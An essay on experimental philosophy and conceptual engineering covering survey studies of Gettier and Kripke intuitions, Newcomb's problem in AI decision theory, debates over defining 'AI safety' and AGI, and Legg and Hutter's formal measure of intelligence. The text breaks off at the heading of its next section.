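People can check that a picture frame is a counterexample to Euler's formula by counting its vertices, edges and faces. Counterexamples to philosophical definitions usually rely on judgment instead. The critic describes a case, judges whether the concept applies, and expects everyone else to agree. Since 2001, some philosophers have tested that expectation by presenting such cases to large numbers of people, in work they call experimental philosophy.

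### Bob, Jill and the Buick

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples, and similar stories are now known as Gettier cases. In one of them, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick has just been stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The argument against the definition is short:

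1. Bob has a justified true belief that Jill drives an American car.
2. Bob doesn't know that she does.
3. So a justified true belief isn't always knowledge.

Step 2 is the intuition. Nearly all specialists accepted it as soon as they read Gettier's paper, and few asked whether other people would.

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave undergraduates at Rutgers University the story and asked whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes". They had reason to expect disagreement, because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes, and Bob's situation is very similar to ordinary knowledge. Most Western students agreed with philosophers that Bob only believes, but most East Asian and South Asian students said that he knows.

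Other stories also divided people. In one, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his guesses about the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of this. About 32 per cent of 189 Western students said he knows the temperature, but only 3 of 25 East Asians did. The difference was no longer significant when scientists sent by the community's elders did the rewiring. In another study, adults in New Brunswick, New Jersey, read about a zoo visitor who correctly identifies a zebra but couldn't have told it from a cleverly disguised mule. Eight of the 24 who had never been to college said he knew it was a zebra, compared with 4 of the 34 who had. But almost nobody in any group thought a gambler with a "special feeling" about a coin knows how it will land.

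Weinberg and colleagues called the results preliminary and claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof. They argued that if a method of finding norms for belief starts from intuitions that vary in this way, it may give different norms to rich and poor people, or to people of different ethnic groups, which they thought was preposterous.

### The difference that disappeared

The conclusion about East Asians and the Gettier car case was based on 23 people. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan repeated the test at Yale with the original wording and 82 East Asian students.

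| Study | Group | People | Answered "only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Western | 66 | 74% |
| Weinberg and colleagues | East Asian | 23 | 43% |
| Weinberg and colleagues | South Asian | 23 | 39% |
| Kim and Yuan | Caucasian | 58 | 86% |
| Kim and Yuan | East Asian | 82 | 85% |

East Asians whose first language was not English answered almost exactly as the others did (84 and 87 per cent), which is evidence against the idea that the Yale students had simply adopted Western habits of thought. Jennifer Nagel in Canada and Hamid Seyedsayamdost, working mainly in Britain, had also looked for the difference without finding it.

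Stich himself later helped to run a much larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, which analysed answers from 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. Machery, Stich and colleagues gave participants a story in which Paul's wife Mary is late home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones. He rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Participants were asked whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital.

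The answer depended on the wording of the question. When the choice was between "he knew" and "he did not know", opinion was split almost evenly at about half of the sites, and in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon most people said he knew. A later question offered the option "he thought he knew ... but he did not actually know this", and roughly 70 to 90 per cent denied that Paul knew at every site but one. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to show much. Machery and colleagues prefer the second question because people sometimes say "know" when they mean "feel certain". That is reasonable, but its wording also raises the possibility that Paul is wrong about what he knows, which may have prompted some people to deny that he knew.

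Hall and colleagues' *A Large Multilab Cross-Cultural Conceptual Replication of Turri et al. (2015)* (2024) is the largest of these studies, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions. One of its three stories is about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal in the woods although it is the only one of its species among many lookalikes. Across the stories, the odds that participants attributed knowledge were 1.86 times as high in ordinary versions as in Gettier versions, and the effect was smallest in Darrel's story. About 43 per cent of participants denied knowledge even in clear cases, so some of the denials in the Gettier versions probably had nothing to do with luck. The judgement that luck matters is widespread but fairly weak, and it varies more with the story than most philosophers had assumed.

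### Who is "Gödel"?

A similar challenge in the philosophy of language has held up better. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Kripke argued instead that a name refers to the person originally given it, through a chain of speakers who learned it from one another. He imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the incompleteness theorem and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If descriptivism were right, someone who knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would be referring to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought the speaker was obviously referring to Gödel, and most philosophers agreed.

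In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) gave two such stories to 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students in Hong Kong, and scored one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. The two groups did not differ significantly on two stories based on another of Kripke's examples, in which nobody fits the description.

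Western students agreed with Kripke only about 57 per cent of the time on a case that philosophers treated as decisive. That result is as awkward for him as the difference between the groups.

Critics suspected that the question was ambiguous. It asked whether a man called John "is talking about" the person who proved the theorem or the person who stole it. That could mean the person John has in mind or the person the name refers to, and those may differ. Others pointed out that the Hong Kong students had answered in English, though Machery and colleagues (2010) presented evidence that this did not explain the result. A participant in Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* cites two papers that found the difference again. In *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) collected 13 studies with 4,691 participants. They write that the effect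 varies a great deal within and between studies and that nobody has convincingly explained why.

Even if the difference is real, it may not matter much to the theory, which rests on several kinds of evidence. Stanley (2008) replied in *What Kripke Should have Said* that the Gödel case is only one of Kripke's many arguments against descriptivism.

### Order effects

A person's judgment about a case can also depend on which case they read before it. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg gave the story of Charles and the rock to 220 undergraduates, some of whom had just read a different story. Students were more willing to say that Charles knows the temperature if they had first read about the gambler with the special feeling, and less willing if they had first read about a clear case of knowledge. The other stories have no bearing on whether Charles knows, so at least some of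 these students were responding to the contrast between stories. Jennifer Wright later found the same instability in unusual cases but not in clear ones, and her participants were less confident about the cases where their answers shifted.

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training removes the effect, comparing 324 professional philosophers with two much larger groups. Their moral cases included the familiar ones in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by killing one, either by turning the trolley onto another track or by pushing a man in front of it. The order of the cases influenced the philosophers about as much as it influenced the comparison groups. It also affected whether the philosophers afterwards endorsed the general principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

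In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and told them to consider other versions of the case. The effect was no smaller for these participants, or for philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue.

### How stable are intuitions overall?

By then, psychologists had discovered that many of their published findings did not replicate. Florian Cova led a project in which 20 teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies from experimental philosophy. About 70 per cent replicated, a much higher rate than large replication projects in psychology had found. But most of the 40 studies tested whether changing a story changes people's answers, so this rate is weak evidence about whether findings of differences between groups replicate. Kim and Yuan used Christian Mott's list of replications to calculate that 85 per cent of studies claiming a demographic effect had failed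 to replicate, compared with 14 per cent of the others.

Joshua Knobe, who helped found the field, concluded that intuitions are surprisingly stable. In a 2019 review he cited 30 studies in which an unexpected pattern found in one demographic group also appeared in others. He later argued that intuitions also remain stable when the situation changes, such as the order in which cases are presented. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich reply that Knobe chose his studies selectively and that a fuller sample shows significant variation.

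Both sides can find support in the story of Paul and the hospital. At 23 of 24 sites, a majority denied that Paul had knowledge, which is the kind of pattern Knobe has in mind. But the size of the majority varied, and so did the answers to the simpler question. The agreement is impressive as evidence of how most people use "know", but it gives less support for using one answer as a premise, because up to three people in ten rejected that answer.

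### Machery's case for suspending judgement

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery drew a general conclusion from such results:

1. People's judgements about many philosophical cases vary with things that have no bearing on the answer, such as the order of the cases or who is judging.
2. The cases have features that make this likely. They are unusual, and they separate properties that normally go together, such as having good evidence and being right because of it.
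3. Most other philosophical cases share these features, so judgements about them are probably unreliable too.
4. We should therefore suspend judgement about such cases, unless we have evidence that people judge a particular one reliably.

His second argument doesn't assume that anyone is unreliable. If two groups disagree and we have no reason to trust one more than the other, we shouldn't side with our own. Machery and colleagues apply this to personality, since nobody can say why more or less conscientious people should be the better judges. They found that more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. They estimate that if 80 per cent of the least conscientious people denied it, only about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would.

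Step 3 is the weak point. Gettier cases are unusual and separate evidence from success, yet large majorities in very different countries give the same answer to at least one of them. So the features in step 2 justify checking a case, but not dismissing it unchecked. Machery's advice is more convincing for cases nobody has checked, especially if a whole theory depends on the answer.

### Expertise and reasons

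The most common reply is that philosophers are experts. Antti Kauppinen objected in 2007 that surveys record quick answers, whereas philosophers rely on what competent speakers say after careful reflection. Machery and colleagues gave their participants a three-question test on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants who got all three questions right had two to three times the odds of denying that Paul knew as those who got none right, which suggests that reflective people lean towards the philosophers' answer. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were reflective and well trained, and the order of the cases still influenced them. Weinberg and colleagues also raised the possibility that philosophers agree partly because students who don't share the standard intuitions leave the subject.

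Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), denied that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. He went through well-known cases and found that philosophers usually argue for their verdicts. In one of Gettier's cases, for example, Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket and expects Jones to get a job, so he believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get it, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. Gettier argued that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because it is made true by the coins in Smith's own pocket, which he has never counted. On Cappelen's view, this argument supports the verdict, and a survey of people's first reactions is irrelevant.

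It's a useful corrective, because a reason can persuade someone who had the opposite reaction. But someone may accept everything Gettier says about the coins and still think that Smith knows. Gettier then has to show that knowledge excludes this kind of luck, and it's hard to see how he could do that without appealing to more cases.

Explication avoids part of the problem. A philosopher's analysis of "knows" is wrong if it implies that Bob doesn't know when in fact he does. But someone replacing the concept may decide the case either way, just as zoologists were free to exclude whales from fish. An insurer could count every justified true belief as knowledge if luck made no difference to the claims it has to settle. Disagreement about Bob would then be a reason to choose an answer rather than suspend judgement.

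Intuitions about cases still matter in explication. Miranda Vilchis, in *Carnapian Explication and the Canberra Plan's Conceptual Analysis*, argues that Carnap's clarification step corresponds roughly to traditional conceptual analysis, since both sort cases by whether the term applies. We also have to judge which cases the old concept covers before we can tell whether the new one is similar enough.

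### Surveys before explication

Joshua Shepherd and James Justus proposed in 2015 that experimental philosophers could help with this step. A survey can show which features of a concept people rely on most, where their answers become uncertain, and whether a word has more than one use. It can also expose judgements that depend on something irrelevant, which an explicator has no reason to preserve. Shepherd and Justus treat the majority's answer as a description of the explicandum rather than as the correct answer, so the theorist still has to decide what to keep.

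The two questions about Paul are a good example, although nobody designed them for this purpose. The gap between the answers suggests that many people use "know" loosely, for a confident belief that turns out to be true, but more strictly when someone reminds them of the difference. A theorist who wants a precise concept of knowledge should say which use she is starting from. A survey might also have helped Carnap, who at first confused two senses of "confirms". If half the respondents had said that a card's being black supports its being the ace of spades, and half had said it doesn't, the two senses would have been easier to notice.

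Pinder, who assessed Strawson's objection, questioned in 2017 whether experimental philosophy has this role in explication, and there are good grounds for doubt. A few examples are often enough for Carnap's clarification step. The explicandum may also be a specialist's concept. A survey of laypeople would have done little to help physicists decide which sense of "force" to make precise. And the theorist can choose which use to improve, so she doesn't need to know how common it is.

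These doubts apply least when a new concept will reach the public under an old name, as "goal" might, because the people who defined it can't easily guess how regulators will read the word.

### Newcomb's problem

Alignment researchers rely on judgements about unusual cases when they choose between decision theories, which are theories of what it is rational to do. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a very good predictor put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take only that box.

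According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000) and people who take both receive $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000), so you should take one. According to causal decision theory, you should consider only what your act can bring about. The million is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

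Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked about Newcomb's problem found the answer obvious, but that they divided about evenly over what it was. Later surveys found a similar split.

| Survey | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009 | 21% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% |
| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | 54% | 46% |

The first two rows come from surveys by David Bourget and Chalmers. The remaining philosophers in those surveys chose neither answer, often because they didn't know the problem well enough. Among the few dozen decision theory specialists surveyed in 2009, about 60 per cent took both boxes and about a quarter took one. The *Guardian* poll had more than 30,000 votes, but readers chose whether to take part.

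In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares used such cases to support a third theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, including in the predictor's model of her. She therefore takes one box. In a case where a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless, the theory also gives the popular answer that she may as well smoke. The evidential theory seems to imply that she should not.

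The surveys count against requiring every acceptable theory to recommend taking one box, because that verdict is disputed, unlike "snow is white" in Tarski's test. A theorist who rejects causal decision theory just because two-boxing seems absurd to her has to explain why it seems sensible to so many specialists. The majority among specialists doesn't settle the question either, since people who find the causal argument persuasive may be more likely to take up the subject.

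The division doesn't affect the calculations or the arguments built on them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow their theory end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and that anyone standing in front of the boxes would still get $1,000 more by taking both. Readers can assess this exchange without first consulting their intuition about the boxes, though they may find that the two sides mean different things by "rational".

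A developer has a more definite question to answer, which is what decision procedure to build into a system. If a predictor will later inspect the program and fill the boxes accordingly, the causal and evidential theories both recommend building a one-boxer, because the design will cause the prediction. The case is less strange for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it to see what it does. But if the predictor filled the boxes before the developer started work, having predicted the design from her earlier papers, the causal theory recommends building a two-boxer and the evidential theory a one-boxer. Knowing what the system is for doesn't settle this disagreement, because both theories are meant to get her the most money.

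## Conceptual engineering and the problem of getting a new concept used

Carnap wrote mainly for scientists and logicians, who can adopt a new concept by agreeing on a definition and using it in their papers. Philosophers now apply similar methods to concepts such as race, marriage and misogyny, which courts and the general public also use, and they judge the results partly by their effects on society. They call this wider project conceptual engineering, a term that Richard Creath had applied to Carnap's work in 1990. Conceptual engineers also have to work out how to get people to use the improved concept, a problem that Carnap seldom had to face.

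### New concepts and old words

Chalmers objects to limiting conceptual engineering to the repair of defective concepts. Engineers build new bridges as well as repairing old ones, and philosophers design concepts from scratch. For example, Miranda Fricker's concept of "epistemic injustice", which covers cases such as a jury disbelieving a witness out of prejudice, did not replace any earlier concept. It gave people a way to talk about something they had often overlooked.

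A philosopher who repairs a concept also has to decide whether to keep the old word. Ned Block thought "consciousness" mixed several things together, and introduced "access consciousness" for one of them, roughly the information a person can use in reasoning and speech. Someone who coins a term like this can easily answer Strawson by admitting that they have changed the subject and saying that the new one is worth discussing. But people are slow to adopt new words, and an old word already has a place in their laws and habits. A civil union, for example, can give same-sex couples some of the rights of marriage without the standing that comes with the word "marriage".

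Chalmers grants that he and Clark could have introduced a new term, "e-believe", in their paper on notebooks and beliefs. They kept "believe" because they thought the notebook's contents were literally beliefs. Even if they were wrong about the word, he thinks calling the contents beliefs encourages people to use the wider concept when they explain what someone does. For purely theoretical purposes, he thinks either word would do.

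Chalmers often prefers to keep both concepts. For example, a campaigner may need a social concept of woman, while a doctor may need a biological one.

### Choosing a concept by its purpose

The social concept he has in mind is Sally Haslanger's. In *Gender and Race* (2000), Haslanger asked which concept of woman would be most useful in fighting injustice. She answered, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She accepted that if society stopped doing this, there would be no women in her sense, although there would still be females. She called the method ameliorative. Its test of a definition, unlike Carnap's, is whether the definition helps people recognise the subordination and end it.

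Katharine Jenkins objected in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that Haslanger's definition leaves out some trans women, since other people may not perceive them as female. The objection is strong by Haslanger's own standard, because a definition meant to reduce injustice should not add to it.

Thomasson's *Conceptual Engineering* (2021), a journal article with the same title as the forum post, offers a way to compare such different projects. Thomasson treats words as tools people have made. A word's function is what it lets people do better than they could without it, whether or not anyone planned this. A word may have several functions, and some, such as those of slurs, are harmful. She takes a word's meaning to be the rules for using it, which cover both when people may apply it and what they may then infer or do. After zoologists narrowed "fish", they could no longer apply it to whales,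 but they could now infer from it how an animal breathes.

On this account there are four main reasons to change a word. It may lead to paradoxes, as "true" does. It may serve its purpose badly, or have a purpose that nobody should want it to serve. Or people may need a word for something new. The test of whether a change succeeded depends on the reason for it. "Death", for example, came to serve its purpose less well. Families, doctors and courts rely on the word to decide when treatment may stop and when heirs may inherit. Once doctors had respirators and could transplant organs, they needed a much more precise concept than earlier doctors had needed.

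### When vagueness is useful

Not every concept needs to become more precise. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Matthieu Queloz (2022) argues that people's reason to accept an engineered concept has to come from what they use it for, and that precision and consistency don't by themselves provide one. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) adds that people sometimes need a vague concept.

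Traffic law shows why both exact and vague concepts can be useful. Police officers need an exact speed limit because they have to decide quickly and treat drivers alike. But the law may also require drivers to take "reasonable care", which is vague. If legislators replaced that phrase with a list of exact rules, a driver could obey every rule and still drive dangerously in a situation the legislators had not foreseen.

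In *Explication or Amelioration?*, Queloz uses this idea to bring Carnap's project and Haslanger's back together. He worries that conceptual engineering is splitting into explication, which pursues exactness, and amelioration, which pursues justice. He thinks both should begin with Carnap's step of clarification, but Carnap asked only whether a listener could predict how the speaker would apply the word. Someone could pass that test for "reasonable care" without knowing why the law uses a vague phrase, and might then make the phrase worse by making it more exact. Queloz wants the engineer to ask which inferences people draw with the concept and which needs explain those inferences, because the engineer can't tell whether the vagueness is a fault without knowing this.

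Diagnosing what people need from a concept is a better starting point than Carnap's and takes little extra work, but it doesn't settle whose needs count. A slumlord and a tenant need different things from "habitable", and even a perfect diagnosis of both needs wouldn't determine which to serve. Haslanger makes that choice at the start by siding with the people whom a practice harms. Carnap could usually avoid it because the scientists he had in mind wanted much the same things from a concept.

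### Can anyone change a meaning?

In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen argued that conceptual engineers have very little power to carry out their proposals. He relied on externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could. Koch and colleagues list the factors that affect meaning on Cappelen's view: expert opinion, a word's history back to its introduction, complicated patterns of use, and what the world is like. Cappelen concluded that changes of meaning are inscrutable, because nobody can know enough about these factors, and mostly beyond anyone's control. He thinks that even the United States Supreme Court, which has police power behind it, failed to change what "person" means when it ruled that corporations are persons.

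Steffen Koch replies that externalism allows for more control than this. He draws partly on Gareth Evans, who pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, others followed him, and it eventually became the island's name. Koch infers that a community can change a word's meaning by using it in a new way for long enough. But Marco Polo wasn't trying to change anything, so the example shows that use can change meaning, not that anyone can do so deliberately.

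Another reply is that conceptual engineers don't care about meaning as externalists understand it. Jared Riggs imagines a case in which the philosopher Richard Rorty persuades everyone to use "justified" for whatever a person can defend to their peers, and everyone's theories improve. An externalist might insist that the word still means what it always did, but Rorty would have everything he wanted. Nado's thought experiment about "marriage" supports the same conclusion.

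Pinder points out that many proposals don't require the public to change how it uses a word. Suppose a football pundit uses "statistician" for a fan who never plays but knows every score and every rule, and then argues that former players make better referees than statisticians. Listeners understand the argument immediately, and the word's public meaning doesn't change. Alignment researchers do the same when they define "optimizer" at the start of a paper. Max Deutsch had objected that conceptual engineers must either change a word's public meaning, which is not feasible, or stipulate a technical meaning, which is trivial. Stipulating a meaning is good enough for a technical paper, but not once the word reaches regulators or journalists.

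Céline Henne separates two problems that this debate tends to treat as one. The first is explaining how a change in the way people use a word could become a change in its meaning, which she compares to transubstantiation. She thinks this problem disappears for anyone who holds that meaning is an abstraction from use. The second is the practical problem of getting people to use the word differently, which remains whatever theory of meaning one holds. Chalmers considers this the hardest part of conceptual engineering and says his own attempts have failed much more often than succeeded.

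### Getting other people to use it

Thomasson draws on research on social norms by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier. People follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and expect disapproval if they break it themselves. Changing a linguistic norm therefore requires changing those expectations, through public argument, an official ruling, or the example of people others imitate. Small changes are more likely to succeed than large ones.

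Thomasson therefore explains the Supreme Court case differently. The rulings were too far from the ordinary use of "person" to change it, but they gave corporations the legal standing that the court intended. Similarly, psychiatrists have a diagnostic definition of "depression" that governs treatment and insurance, while everyone else still uses the word for ordinary misery. Psychiatrists had no such trouble with "bipolar disorder", because it had no everyday use to compete with. The psychologist George Weinberg succeeded with "homophobia" partly because people could guess its meaning from its parts. The word also suggested that hostility to gay people was irrational, which helped shift attention from curing homosexuality to curing the hostility.

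Other people may have an incentive to block a conceptual engineer's work, and *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* recommends planning for such cases. Gibbons warns in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention* that an attempt to introduce a concept can also produce the opposite of its intended effect.

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber don't think it would be good to make new concepts easy to implement everywhere. Some professions depend on coordinated changes in terminology and have good reason to let an institution enforce them. But in politics, they argue, making new concepts easy to impose would go against the idea of liberal democracy. A government that could decide how all its citizens use "extremist" could settle many political disputes without having to argue for its position. *Conceptual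 economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026) goes further and rejects the image of an engineer. On its account, people constantly create, contest and police concepts, and a philosopher with a proposal is just one more participant. That seems true of "AI safety" and "AGI", where the people proposing definitions also have a stake in which ones are adopted.

### What should "AI safety" mean?

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies conceptual engineering to the term "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept that explains what unites the research programmes everyone already counts as AI safety, and that helps to reduce the harms AI systems cause. The first purpose resembles Carnap's, and the second resembles Haslanger's.

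They defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare it with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

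| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the harm from misinformation that today's models produce | Yes | No | Only with engineering methods |
| Testing whether small changes to an input can fool a current model | Yes | Only if it bears on future catastrophes | Yes |
| Arguing philosophically that advanced AI would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explaining a decision to someone only because they are owed an explanation | No | No | No |

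Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if someone put it to them, but in practice apply a narrower one. Haslanger distinguishes these as the manifest concept, which people take themselves to be using, and the operative concept, which determines what they include.

Their argument about unity is convincing. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, and researchers can study both with the same methods. A definition that put the two in different fields would hide this connection. They add that a definition broader than their own would include projects with no common aim.

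For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. The first funds projects and consults experts according to how much they can contribute to reducing harm. The other two do the same within narrower limits, so they miss some good projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first would prevent more harm. They recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, that researchers on social and catastrophic harms share conferences and journals, and that policymakers listen to both groups.

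They consider the objection that work on catastrophes would lose its priority, and answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. They suspect that this work doesn't reduce more harm than other work, but if it does, the first community will still put it first.

The weakness is that Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community ranks projects by merit, and adopting a broad definition doesn't make anyone do that. A real funder with a broad definition might prefer harms that are easy to measure or in the news, and a narrow definition might protect work on a danger that nobody can measure yet. Dror complains in *What's Wrong With "Conceptual Amelioration"?* that people who engineer concepts for social purposes often give no plausible account of how the change would work in an imperfect world, and the complaint fits this case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a company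 could use the Catastrophic Conception to talk about safety while resisting regulation. But a company could do the same with the definition they propose, by improving its hate speech filter and ignoring everything else.

Chalmers might suggest keeping both concepts under different names. This would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose a separate discipline for existential risks whatever it is called. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about how to organise research, and it would continue even if everyone agreed on the word.

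The broad definition would bring money and political influence to people who study bias, privacy and misinformation, while the one centred on catastrophic risk favours the groups that already dominate the field. The Engineering Conception would exclude some of Kirk-Giannini's own work on catastrophic risk. Knowing who gains or loses from a definition helps to predict who will resist it, but doesn't show that the definition is wrong.

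In 2025, two of the government institutions best placed to spread a definition of "AI safety" dropped the phrase from their names. In February the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had cited the American institute's mission statement as an example of the broad conception.

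### What counts as AGI?

People disagree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive partly because they disagree about what would count as having it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but forecasters need a condition that someone can check, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "most".

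Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions on the subject, and its list of July 2026 shows a date for each.

| Question | What the AI must do | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |

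The two dates are about four years apart. Each question drew about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters on the same site, so the gap is probably due more to the definitions than to who answered. A forecast can also leave out a condition. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is then only 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), although a headline might give 2050 as their date.

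Definitions of AGI also don't form a simple scale from easy to hard. A stricter definition might require a system to outperform the best professionals in every desk job. A system without a robot could meet it and still fail the second Metaculus test, which requires assembling a model car. The weaker Metaculus question requires a system to pass the kind of Turing test that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a competition last held in 2019. The forecast for 2028 is therefore partly a guess about when someone will bother to run the right tests on a single system, so two people whose dates for AGI are years apart may expect the same technology.

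A benchmark with "AGI" in its name can cause a similar confusion. Suppose a company announces that its new model gets almost every task on such a benchmark right, and many readers conclude that AGI has arrived. The organisation that runs the benchmark replies that a high score doesn't make the model AGI.

This is consistent, because passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But unless people say beforehand what would be sufficient, outsiders can't tell this reasonable position from monster-barring, in which someone adds a new condition each time a system meets the old ones.

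The definition of AGI has sometimes had financial consequences. Under terms OpenAI once described on its website, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a less demanding definition, and Microsoft from a more demanding one. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. That is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with what others mean by intelligence. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

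Queloz's question about needs suggests that no single definition will suit everyone. Researchers who use "AGI" as a name for a distant ambition can leave it vague, since they would gain little from arguing about the boundary. A contract needs a precise definition if rights or payments depend on the term. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs a threshold for that capability and may not need the word "AGI" at all. If one definition prevails, it will probably be because a law or contract attaches consequences to it, as psychiatrists did with "depression". Even then, the public may keep using the word as loosely as before.

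## Formal definitions of intelligence and agency judged by Carnap's criteria

Disputes about "AGI" are hard to settle partly because people don't agree on what intelligence is. Computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of "intelligence" and "agent". Few of them mention Carnap, but they offer precise replacements for everyday concepts, so we can judge each replacement by his criteria of similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

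### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began by clarifying the explicandum, as Carnap advised. They looked for what ten psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and numerical rewards and responds with actions. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester can set any task by deciding what to reward.

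Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's theory.

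Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate why simple environments should count for more. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and a player who answers "yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player says "yes" every time, but anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round is shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given the evidence, which requires preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Their weights give higher scores to agents that do this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the preference for simplicity is built into the definition, so no result about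 intelligence in this sense can be evidence for that preference.

The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that remembers two steps scores higher still, because it can learn that alternating between two actions is rewarded. Planning also raises the score. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns at least five times as much as resting.

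AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Because K is not computable, no computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random infinite sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. Legg and Veness developed a prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

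### Changing the reference machine

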